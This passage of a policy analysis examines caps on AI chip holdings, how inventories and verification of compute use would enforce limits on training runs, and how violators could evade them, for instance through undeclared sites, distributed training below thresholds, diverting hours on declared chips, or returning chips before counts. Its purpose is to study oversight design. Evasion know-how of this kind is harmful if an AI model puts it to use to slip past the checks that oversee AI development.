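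Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies separately rent 5 million TPP each at the same data centre, exceeding the threshold only when their rentals are counted together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear whether operators must count the rentals together. For a training-run limit, the answer should depend on whether the companies might train a model together.

The rule leaves out data centres in the US because chips installed there haven't been exported. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from them. A global limit on training runs would have to count the chips in US data centres, along with Chinese-made chips that fall outside US export law.

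Providers could supply most of the data needed to total each customer's computing power, since each knows how much it sells. But they would all have to report their customers to one authority, using the same identifiers, so that it could match subsidiaries to their parents and combine the figures. The November rule requires suppliers and data centres to collect much of the ownership information, but not to send the government a list of all their customers.

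## Setting a cap on holdings

Once a regulator knows which entity each chip counts against, it can set a maximum. Different proposals would limit the number of chips one company holds, the rate at which it adds more, the number in one building, the number that factories make, the number that inspectors can't see, or the share a company may use for its own research. Some of these limits would make a forbidden training run take a long time, while others would mainly slow research.

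### Ceilings on a company's holding and its growth

A per-entity cap bars any company from holding more than a set amount of computing power. A regulator can choose how much warning it wants, then use the time-to-breach formula to calculate the cap. A cap at MIRI's figure of 16 H100-equivalents gives about two years' warning under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. For the same warning, the cap could be 160 under a limit of 10^25 FLOP and about 16,000 under 10^27.

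A company under such a cap can't quickly exceed the limit on training runs, even if it uses all its chips, so inspectors don't have to watch them as closely. But several companies could pool their chips to exceed it sooner. The cap also has to fall whenever the limit on training runs does, and each cut forces companies that had complied to give up more chips.

A ceiling on growth is less demanding for current owners because they keep the chips they have, but for the same reason it does little to enforce a limit on training runs. A developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents can reach 10^27 FLOP in about a week, however slowly it buys more. A growth ceiling can, however, stop research from speeding up as holdings expand.

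A percentage ceiling on growth favors large holders, while a fixed ceiling favors small ones. If every company may grow by 20% a year, a holder of 1.74 million H100-equivalents can add 348,000 and a holder of 10,000 can add 2,000, so the gap widens. If every company may add 50,000 a year, the large one can grow by 3% and the small one can become six times as big. Any growth rule also needs a starting date earlier than its announcement, or companies will buy as much as they can before it applies.

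### Limits on production and on sites

A government can apply a production limit at the few factories that make AI chips, without knowing who holds the existing chips. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues include such a limit. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the US and China, as the agreement's governing council, could limit annual production to enough chips to replace ageing ones and expand the stock modestly. The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing from the agreement.

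That would be a very large cut. At the 3.3-fold growth mentioned earlier, the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow by about 46 million in a year. Replacing a fifth of the stock each year would take about 4 million, less than a tenth as many. Like a cap on holdings, the quota would have to be set in H100-equivalents, not chips.

A production limit doesn't determine who gets the chips. The richest companies could keep adding to their holdings by outbidding others for new chips or buying old ones, and the existing stock would still be enough for a training run that exceeds any of the proposed limits.

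A cap on each site would keep the chips in any one building below the number needed for a fast training run. Inspectors could check it without identifying the tenants. But it would spread chips over more buildings. At 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, the 2025 stock would need more than 2,000 sites. Scher and colleagues propose consolidating chips instead. Under their agreement, a state may not spread its chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the agreement's technical body can order it to consolidate further. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

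Slow links between groups of chips could achieve much of what a site ceiling is meant to achieve. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a large building wired with slow cables could run models for users but not train large ones. However, developers might find training methods that need less communication, which is one reason the draft agreement restricts research on distributed training.

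### Keeping chips in monitored facilities

MIRI's rule caps only the chips a holder may keep unmonitored, at 16 H100-equivalents. A company could own a million chips as long as they were all in declared facilities. Governments don't have to take ownership of the chips. A large data centre stays where it is, and its operator admits inspectors. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work that way.

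States would have heavier obligations. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities and submit a register of them, and then update the register at least every 90 days. Each transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

This design preserves the most lawful use because it restricts where chips are, not how many there are. It also depends most on verifying how the chips are used. A monitored facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so an inspector who checks the hardware once a month could not tell whether it had.

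### Reserving a share for outside users

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 would limit how companies use their compute, not how much they hold. A leading US developer could use at most 5% of its compute to improve capabilities. It would have to use minimum shares for two other purposes, for example 70% for running models for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Raising the minimum for outside customers to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

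A company could try to get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that the declared outside use was real.

Because of the duty to publish, those auditors don't have to tell safety research from capability research, which the group thinks a regulator would find very difficult. A company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid using their company's best unreleased code, which would make their results less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the rules on what must be public, and raise the share later.

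A share rule can't enforce a run limit on a large developer. OpenAI holds 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is 87,000, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about four and a half months and 10^24 in about three hours. The rule would slow OpenAI's research at first, since the company was using roughly half its compute for R&D. But if its holding grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 5% of it would exceed the amount it originally used for R&D within two years. To keep slowing research, the rule would need a limit on the growth of holdings or a share that shrank each year.

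It also needs an accurate count, because a percentage means little if the total is wrong. If OpenAI had another 87,000 H100-equivalents that the auditors didn't know about, it could double the compute it used on capabilities and its declared figures would still comply.

### The proposed ceilings and present holdings

Koopmanschap and Barten list ceilings in FLOP/s for two of the plans, 10^19 for Miotti and colleagues' and 10^20 for Aguirre's. Their comparison doesn't specify the numerical precision, so the table shows conversions for both readings. The last column is based on a 16-bit ceiling and a training run in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

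| Proposal | Ceiling | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Time for a holder at the ceiling to reach the plan's run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored | 16 | 16 | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 5,050 | 3.2 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 50,500 | 116 days (10^27 FLOP) |

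Miotti's ceiling is more than 600 times MIRI's, but Miotti's run limit is also a thousand times higher, so the two plans give similar warning before a holder could exceed the run limit. Aguirre sets the same run limit as Miotti but a ceiling ten times as high, so a holder could stay within the ceiling and still exceed the run limit in four months. His plan therefore relies more on licensing and on controls built into the chips. Miotti and Aguirre both also require licences at a hundredth of their ceilings, about 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre.

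All of the leading developers are far above these ceilings. On the 16-bit reading, OpenAI's estimated use at the end of 2025 was about 170 times Miotti's ceiling and 17 times Aguirre's. The estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI examined, was about 61 times Miotti's ceiling and six times Aguirre's. Even the chips that G42 has permission to buy would exceed Aguirre's ceiling by about a fifth.

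These multiples are based on applying the ceilings to a whole company. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^20 FLOP/s as the capacity of a cluster. If the ceiling applies to each cluster, OpenAI could comply by dividing its chips into 18 clusters that never worked together. An agreement needs to define whether its limit applies to a company or a cluster, because a company-wide limit would require OpenAI to sell most of its hardware rather than rewire it.

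### What happens to the surplus

If companies sell the chips they hold above a ceiling, the total number of chips stays the same. The five developers Epoch AI covers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Under Aguirre's ceiling, applied to companies, they could keep half a million in total, and the remaining 5.6 million or so would bring 56 more holders up to the ceiling. Developers that rent chips would end a contract instead of selling, and the owner might then exceed the ceiling. There may not be enough separate buyers, and those that exist may be harder to inspect than five well-known companies.

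A second possibility is to turn off the surplus chips and seal them. Scher and colleagues would require this wherever inspectors can't be sure enough what chips are doing, with continual checks that the hardware stays off. Sealing is simple to verify but expensive. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour used earlier, leaving a million H100-equivalents idle would forgo $13 billion to $26 billion a year. Sealed chips also add to the compute overhang, since whoever breaks the seals can use all of them at once.

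Supervised use avoids most of that cost. The chips keep running existing models for customers while inspectors check that nobody uses the chips for training. The danger is again that a country could quickly resume training, and Scher and colleagues mention several safeguards. US and Chinese officials could each install switches that can permanently disable the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also place the chips in third countries that would seize them if a party withdrew. Their draft includes none of these measures, but it would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

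Destroying the surplus chips would give the longest warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and the factories that make them were gone. But they don't think the extra warning is clearly worth losing the chips' lawful uses. They suggest the US government could take chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes, which requires compensation.

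### Legal precedents

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an old example of a cap backed by an inventory. It limited the displacement of warships, and its parties listed their largest ships with tonnages, gave notice of replacements and scrapped dozens of vessels. But battleships were much easier to count than chips, and governments owned all of them.

The closest precedent for chips is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the rule gave 19 low-risk destinations generally unrestricted access, gave 25 embargoed ones almost none, and let all other countries receive chips up to a limit. The White House put the ordinary limit at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. A single buyer could also import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

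The rule also limited companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approved data-centre operator. One had an allocation for each country, and the other faced limits on where it could place its computing power. Overall, the rule set a ceiling for each country, a limit on each buyer's growth and a restriction on location, but these applied only to exports and left holdings inside the US uncapped. A country that received its full allocation of 50,000 H100s and used them all in one training run could reach 10^27 FLOP in under eight months.

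The allocations were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce them. According to Katten, the November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded them, along with the country tiers and the scheme for approved data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced".

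The January 2026 rule on sales of H200s and similar chips to China limits the total computing power of each product a seller ships there to half of what it ships to customers in the US. This keeps China's purchases of a given chip below America's, but it sets no fixed maximum, because the Chinese allowance rises with US sales. It also doesn't restrict how much any one Chinese company may accumulate. The limit has probably had little effect so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

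### Objections and replies

A cap could hurt people who use AI services. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's compute was serving them, and that half alone is more than eight times Aguirre's ceiling. A ceiling on all of a company's chips would interrupt those services unless other companies ran the models instead.

Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting chips in supervised use, and the AI Futures Project's rule would raise the share for customers from about half to 70%. Under every version, users would still lose the better models they would otherwise have had. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They consider these losses smaller than the risk of extinction, so a reader who thinks that risk is remote has little reason to accept them.

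Caps can also protect incumbents. A production limit makes existing chips more valuable to their current owners, and a percentage limit on growth locks in the ranking of the largest holders. An equal ceiling per entity instead constrains the largest holders most. The AI Futures Project argues that compute rules at least apply equally to every leading company. Compared with rules based on experts' judgements of risk, they would be harder for officials to use against a company they dislike, and a bribe to ignore a violation would be easier to expose. That advantage weakens if officials can grant exceptions. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise some, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

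The reaction to the Diffusion Rule shows how governments respond when another country limits how many chips they can have. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, countries subject to the limits strongly opposed them, and the European Commission said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Equal ceilings for all companies, including American ones, would address the complaint about unequal treatment but not the one about foreign control. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, and countries outside the agreement would be denied chips. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason to join, but a government with no seat on the council might call this coercion.

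The hardest objection to a national cap is that it restrains only one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, and conclude that a halt must be global. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year, and thinks a temporary national slowdown would still be worthwhile because China might follow, and even if it didn't, the experience would help in setting up a later agreement. US companies' security is also too weak to keep other states from stealing their models, so time spent improving it could leave the US with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

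The group adds that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This would be easier under some caps than others. A company could move chips from customers back to research within days, and inspectors could unseal idle chips almost as quickly, but a country that had cut chip production might need years to restore it. Caps that can be reversed quickly are also easier to abandon for bad reasons.

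### Whether counting must come first

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path where counting comes well before any limit. The US and China would start by tracking chips and making limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential annual lists of data centres and their capacities, and test ways of verifying how chips are being used. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps. The researchers call this a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it over other paths.

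The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues moves much faster. The ban on large runs starts at once, and the inventory follows within 120 days. But the treaty allows two years to register the smallest clusters, so for much of that time the ban would cover chips that nobody had found. Default rules fill part of this gap. Factories that inspectors can't track must stop producing AI chips, and chips whose use inspectors can't verify must stay off. Scher and colleagues also warn against waiting, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities in the meantime. Registering clusters in stages could likewise give states time to hide some.

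The AI Futures Project thinks the US could begin slowing its own companies with essentially no preparation, because the few leading developers are already known and all are subject to US law. An international limit imposed without preparation would be much cruder, and the group says each country might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time.

A cap on a handful of large companies can therefore start before the inventory is complete, since a missing cluster of 1,000 chips would hardly affect it. But 12 days on that cluster would be enough to break a worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A government could similarly start early by capping only the largest holdings, then lower the cap as the count improved.

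### Where the main parties stand

MIRI wants a worldwide halt and regards its thresholds as best guesses that need further study. It acknowledges that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist. Support for slowing down has grown within the AI industry. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace AI development.

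In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is a cap on chips, although an agreement on pace could include one. Embedded evaluators would resemble the auditors that a share rule needs. Amodei also said at the UN that Anthropic would slow its development, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*.

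Neither government has moved toward a cap. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to this American account of the meeting, the agreement does not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, and US laboratories need to keep their lead. At their Washington summit in September, Xi had stressed that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with a cap but doesn't require one. Bharath Reddy, writing in the Indian Express, expects the two countries to cooperate on incidents and safety standards instead, because neither will hold back while the other might not.

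Chip makers have the most direct financial reason to oppose limits on volume. Nvidia and AMD argued against the Diffusion Rule because they said countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to China. That argument has some force against a cap that one country imposes on its exports, but much less against one that also binds Chinese manufacturers. Among the chip makers' customers, several prominent US technology firms publicly criticised the rule, while other AI companies supported it.

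## Testing whether the count is accurate enough for the limit

Every inventory will miss some chips. The number it can miss before the limit on training runs becomes unenforceable depends on the limit itself and on how quickly the authorities would find and stop a forbidden run.

### The largest undeclared holding a limit can tolerate

The time-to-breach formula starts from a holding and gives a time. Rearranging it gives the largest holding that could not finish a forbidden run within a given time:

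N = C / (P × u × T)

C is again the limit in FLOP, P is the peak rate of one chip, and u is the utilisation. T is the time from the start of a forbidden run until somebody stops it. A violator with fewer than N undeclared chips would still be training when the authorities arrived, while one with more would have finished and could already have copied the weights.

At the rate used above, 10^15 useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, and with T at 90 days (7.776 million seconds), a limit of 10^24 FLOP gives

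10^24 / (10^15 × 7.776×10^6) ≈ 129

The table shows the result for other limits and other values of T, in H100-equivalents.

| Time to detect and stop a run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,650 | 16,500 | 1.65 million |
| 30 days | 386 | 3,860 | 386,000 |
| 90 days | 129 | 1,290 | 129,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 317 | 31,700 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect searchers to find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. A single site would have to be about 13 times that size to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the limit were 10^24, a site could be 78 times the size needed to reach it in 90 days and still be hard to find. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach about 8×10^25 FLOP in that time, so a regulator that can't find smaller sites could not enforce a lower limit on 90-day runs, even if each violator had only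 one site. If deliberate concealment can hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out, the lowest enforceable limit rises to about 8×10^26, just under the 10^27 that Miotti and Aguirre propose.

The 90-day value for T is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. When chips disappear from a declared site, T includes the time until the next count and the time needed to investigate and act. MIRI's draft requires states to update their registers at least every 90 days, so all 90 days could pass before an investigation began.

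For undeclared chips, T depends on the search. In the invented example given earlier, three independent methods together had a 79% chance of finding a hidden site within a year. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance of finding the site within 90 days is only about 32%. Searchers would need 18 months to be 90% sure of finding it, and the tolerable holding under a limit of 10^27 would fall to about 21,000 H100-equivalents. The search had only a 23% chance of finding the careful violator in the same example within a year. Being 90% sure of finding that violator would take almost nine years, and the tolerable holding would be about 3,600 H100-equivalents. A value for T is therefore of little use without the probability of detection by then.

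### How exact the world total must be

At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. The tolerable holding under a limit of 10^27 FLOP is 129,000, or 0.64% of that total. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP it is 129, or one part in 155,000.

A 1% error in the count amounts to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Together, these would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days and 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes.

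Public estimates are nowhere near this accurate. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The gap between those figures is ten times the tolerable holding under the highest proposed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in less than 12 days if used in one training run. Authorities with access to sales records and serial numbers should do far better, but they would have to improve on these figures by a factor of about eight for a limit of 10^27 FLOP and by a factor of thousands for 10^24.

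The missing chips probably don't all belong to one owner. If ten unconnected owners had 100,000 each, none could reach 10^27 in under 116 days, and an authority that needed 90 days would stop them all. So the error that matters is the number of missing chips that one violator could use together. But an authority doesn't know who has the chips it hasn't found, so it would be wise to assume that a single violator has them unless there is evidence that they are scattered.

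### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has a similar problem with nuclear material, and has set figures for how large a loss inspectors should detect and how quickly. A "significant quantity" is roughly enough to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a bomb.

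A chip agreement could use N and T in the same way. It might define a significant quantity as 129 H100-equivalents and timely detection as detection within 90 days.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector who sees all of them can count them exactly. Plants that process plutonium in bulk have to measure it, which always involves some error. At a plant that handled 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen any. Ansari notes that the IAEA doesn't rely on its accounts alone, but also uses inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental sampling.

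Most of the other differences make chips a harder case than plutonium. A significant quantity is an amount of material, but N is a rate of work, so someone with fewer chips can do the same training run by taking longer. With 65 H100-equivalents instead of 129, the run takes about 180 days instead of 90, whereas someone with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't make one by waiting. The number of chips needed for a given capability also keeps falling, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

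Diverted chips can also be returned, whereas plutonium inside a bomb stays missing from the accounts. An owner could remove a few hundred chips after an inspection, train a model on them, and return them before the next count, so the accounts would still balance. Seals and cameras would catch this, and an unannounced visit might. Environmental sampling can find particles of enriched uranium on a wall long after the work that produced them, but inspectors have no equivalent test for returned chips, because a chip carries no comparable trace of the programs it has run.

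The largest difference is conversion time. A state with low-enriched reactor fuel has to enrich it further before it can make a weapon, so the IAEA allows itself a year. Declared chips in a data centre need only different code to start a run that breaks the limit, so the warning time for them is the length of the run, however accurate the count is.

### How an adequate count becomes inadequate

When a regulator lowers the limit to keep up with better algorithms, N falls in proportion. The rates cited earlier were a doubling of efficiency every nine months, a tripling each year and, in one estimate, a tenfold gain each year.

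| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Tolerable holding after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 51,000 | 20,000 | 2.8 years |
| Threefold | 43,000 | 14,300 | 2.3 years |
| Tenfold | 12,900 | 1,290 | 1.1 years |

All three rows start from 129,000 H100-equivalents, the tolerable holding for a limit of 10^27 FLOP and a T of 90 days. At these rates, within one to three years even the highest proposed limit would become too low for physical searches to support. These dates are rough because the rates come from past systems and differ by a factor of four. Restrictions on algorithm research might push the dates back, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody has yet worked out how much they could slow the decline.

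Hidden chips would remain a problem even as they wore out. If a fifth of an undeclared stock failed each year and the owner couldn't replace it, but better algorithms tripled the capability each chip could produce every year, the surviving chips could after one year produce 2.4 times as much capability as the whole stock could at the start.

Newer chips don't change N in H100-equivalents, but they reach it with fewer servers. A holding of 129 H100s fills 17 servers of eight chips each. By Epoch AI's conversion for the B300's generation, about 52 chips in seven servers would match it. These chips also do about 25% more work for the same electricity, so searchers who can find a site of 10 megawatts would miss sites of up to 12,500 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, even as the largest site they can tolerate missing gets smaller.

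The permitted percentage error also shrinks as the world's stock grows. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in a year, 129,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.2% of the total instead of 0.64%. If the limit also fell to a third of its current level, the permitted error would be about 0.065%. At these rates, the permitted percentage error would shrink about tenfold every year.

Baker and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that no agreement is likely to prevent a specific capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced development so that governments can understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. If the defences needed more time, governments could restrict chip manufacturing or algorithms research that uses a lot of compute, which the researchers call costly. On this view, an accounting system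 is useful only for a limited time, and its designers should decide what they want to achieve in that time.

### Training spread over distant sites

The analysis so far assumes that each hidden site works alone. Ordinary training depends on the fast links inside a data centre, but newer methods need far less communication between sites. In these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average them.

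*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models how well training across scattered sites would work under MIRI's draft agreement. It assumes that each site stays below the 16-chip line, that training can take two years, and that the sites are linked by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links in modern data centres. In the model, such a network could still exceed 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, but the hardware for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $3.8 billion.

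Spreading a run across sites wastes some of the computation, mainly because the copies of the model diverge and their average is worse than a single copy trained on ample data. Rahman estimates that the smallest run would be about 80% as effective as the same number of operations in one place. The figure falls to about 15% for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model that took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. At 100 megabits per second, distributed training costs roughly three times as much as training in one building.

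Distributed training is also less efficient because small sites don't have enough memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that a distributed run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in one place would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2×10^25 FLOP.

These losses reduce what a violator gains, but they don't change the legal position, since the chips still perform the operations. If a regulator cared only about the resulting capability, an efficiency of 15% would raise the tolerable holding for a 10^24 limit from 129 to about 860 H100-equivalents, which is still far below the detection point.

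The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs. Rahman says the extrapolations mostly underestimate performance, and a recent run supports that. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on scattered hardware that spent 94.5% of its time computing rather than waiting for data. Its developers compressed the exchanged updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, nearly ten times the compression the simulator assumed. Covenant-72B is much larger than the earlier decentralised runs that Ansari cites, which reached about 10 billion weights, but it is still much smaller than Llama 3.1-405B, so the 15% figure remains untested.

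A developer can also combine large sites. Rahman cites a 2025 analysis that found it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total.

A searcher's ability to find large sites doesn't limit the total compute that could be hidden in smaller ones. Thirteen sites of just under 10,000 H100-equivalents each would total about 129,000, and each might escape notice. If a run spread across sites kept only half its efficiency, it would need 26 sites to reach the same capability. More sites would involve more staff and suppliers, any of whom might report the project, but no single building would have to look unusual.

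Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower programmes and registration rules based on memory as well as computing rate. A memory threshold equal to the memory of sixteen H100s would require the owners of several of the modelled sites to register them, even though those sites don't exceed the 16-chip threshold for computing rate.

### Hiding a run and hiding the chips

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. It adds that a developer who continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, so the ability to check could affect whether it does.

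The usual reply is that a violator has to hide the chips as well as the training run. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They expect secret data centres to be hard to detect and distributed training to let many of them act as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, replies to Anthropic that a pause would be unenforceable without control of the supply chain, including physical verification.

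The reply is strongest for chips that factories haven't made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking new chips still works when the limit falls, because an inspector follows each chip. A secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today. The reply is weaker for the million or so existing chips that may remain unaccounted for, and for Chinese production that foreign inspectors can't see.

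How well Anthropic's comparison holds depends on the limit. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 129 H100s need about 180 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary office building, which makes them much easier to hide than a missile silo. The 129,000 needed for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 180 megawatts, so it would be very difficult to put them in one place without anyone noticing.

But the reply is about chips, not the training runs Anthropic wrote about. An entity could violate the limit using only registered chips, so it would not need to hide any hardware.

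### What declared chips are doing

A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 280 million H100-equivalent hours, whether the chips are hidden or declared. A developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, has about 3.8 billion hours available in 90 days. It could complete the run by diverting 7.4% of those hours. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would need to divert 0.0074%.

The tolerable error therefore has to cover unexplained hours on declared chips as well as missing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could combine the two, keeping each too small to attract attention, so they suggest halving the threshold for each. For a limit of 10^27 and a T of 90 days, the regulator could then tolerate about 64,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, plus unexplained use of declared chips equal to running another 64,000 full-time.

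Knowing how many hours chips spent on training would not be enough either. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate a model's attempts at a task are doing inference, as they are when they answer users' questions. An inspector could correctly confirm that a building did no training even though its chips generated data for training elsewhere.

Developers can also improve what a model achieves by giving it more computing time for each answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that such "reasoning" methods undermine rules based on the size of pre-training runs. The January 2025 draft relied partly on reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains, which some people disputed at the time. The objection doesn't depend on those reports, because a limit on training would not cover any capability gained from extra computing time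 per answer.

Ansari lists several ways a developer could stay below a threshold in each run and still end up with a stronger model, including fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, or enlarging a model after its first training run. Ten permitted runs might therefore be unrelated products or stages of a single product. To tell which, an inspector would need to know which model each run started from and where its data came from. The essay *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise doubts that checking broad totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, would be enough.

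### How ready the checks on use are

Scher and Thiergart call the aim of usage verification "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify the record by several methods, and the operator then shows that the hours left unverified are too few for a forbidden run. This resembles the balance equation for chips, but it counts hours instead of chips.

Inspectors can check declared work by rerunning some of it. The operator records the code, inputs and results, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the calculations on a cluster that both sides trust, then compare the results. Taps on the network cables can record what passed between the chips, which makes it harder for the operator to substitute a harmless job afterwards. Power meters provide a cruder check on whether chips recorded as idle were in fact working.

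| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | They can't watch everything continuously |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Usable now | They omit companies' own chips and use of other providers |
| Power measurement | Usable now as a rough check | It can't separate AI training from other heavy computing |
| Automatic classification of work | Usable where operators cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deception |
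| Network taps and rerunning declared work | Pilots | Both sides must trust the equipment |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | No efficient and provably secure method exists |

Most of these ratings follow Ansari, who assessed the methods in April 2026. The classifiers used measurements such as power draw and network traffic, and identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. At that rate, a provider running 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong, and the operators in the test weren't trying to disguise anything. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

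Measurement error matters much more under a low limit. Suppose power readings left 5% of the work at a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. That is the full-time work of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours but would take more than six years to reach 10^27. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100-equivalents running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's limit, so a system that worked exactly as intended could still miss a run of that size.

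Inspectors would have less to check if the slow links described earlier kept groups of chips from training together. Scher and Thiergart favour this approach and give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to other chips. If those were H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about 90 days. The restriction would work far better under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which the same group would need about 250 years to reach. Compression like Covenant-72B's also weakens the restriction, because smaller updates fit through slower links.

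Some of this equipment now exists outside research papers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the company's pilot of network taps and rerun calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo builds such systems and has a commercial interest in their adoption, so the independent tests of Lucid's equipment are likely to provide more useful evidence.

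Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready. In the meantime, if the parties to an agreement can't verify what some declared chips are doing, they would have to keep those chips switched off or accept that the owner might be using them for a forbidden run.
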